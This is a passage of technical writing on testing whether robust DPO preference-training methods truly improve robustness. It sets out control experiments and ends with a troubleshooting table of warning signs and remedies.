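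Comparing the robust model with early-stopped DPO tests whether the robust method has simply learnt less. The developer saves DPO checkpoints throughout training and plots each one's accuracy under the shift against its accuracy without the shift. If the robust model lies on the resulting curve, stopping DPO earlier would have produced the same trade-off.

A larger $\beta$ tests whether staying closer to the reference is enough. Losses at different values of $\beta$ are not comparable, because $\beta$ is part of the margin. For example, a policy whose two log-ratios differ by 40 has a loss of 0.018 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.513 at $\beta=0.01$. The developer should therefore compute every model's worst-case loss at the same $\beta$, or compare accuracies.

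Random embedding noise with the same root mean square length as the adversary's moves tests whether the direction of those moves matters. In the running example, a harmful move of one unit lowers the margin by 2, but with 4,096 features a random move of that length typically changes it by about 0.03. If noise improves the model as much as the gradient penalty does, the penalty's benefit didn't come from finding harmful directions.

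A comparison with label smoothing tests whether a finite target margin explains the gain. Label smoothing is an especially close control for the label penalty Jian and Yang use. It is also a useful control for WDPO, whose penalty sets no finite target margin.

The evidence for robustness is strongest if the method beats all four controls under the shift, by a wider margin than without it, and its worst-case loss is also lower than theirs under the same searches.

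| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate's value is below a proven lower bound | The surrogate misses long moves | Report the lower bound and calibrate at a smaller radius |
| The two bounds for a transformer agree exactly | Both use the same list of replacements | Add new starting points and treat the upper figure as an estimate |
| The estimated worst case rises with every extra search step | The search is incomplete | Follow the margin's slope and let the linear program split the probability |
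| The penalty nears zero while training margins grow | The model has become confident or memorised labels | Measure on held-out comparisons and try label smoothing |
| The surrogate and the exact value rank calibration checkpoints differently | The radius is too large for the surrogate | Choose checkpoints by their brackets |
| The method helps as much without a shift as with one | Regularisation or a poorly tuned baseline | Tune $\beta$ and the stopping point for DPO |
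| Random noise gives the same gain | The adversary's direction adds nothing | Use the noise, which is cheaper, and don't credit the worst-case objective |
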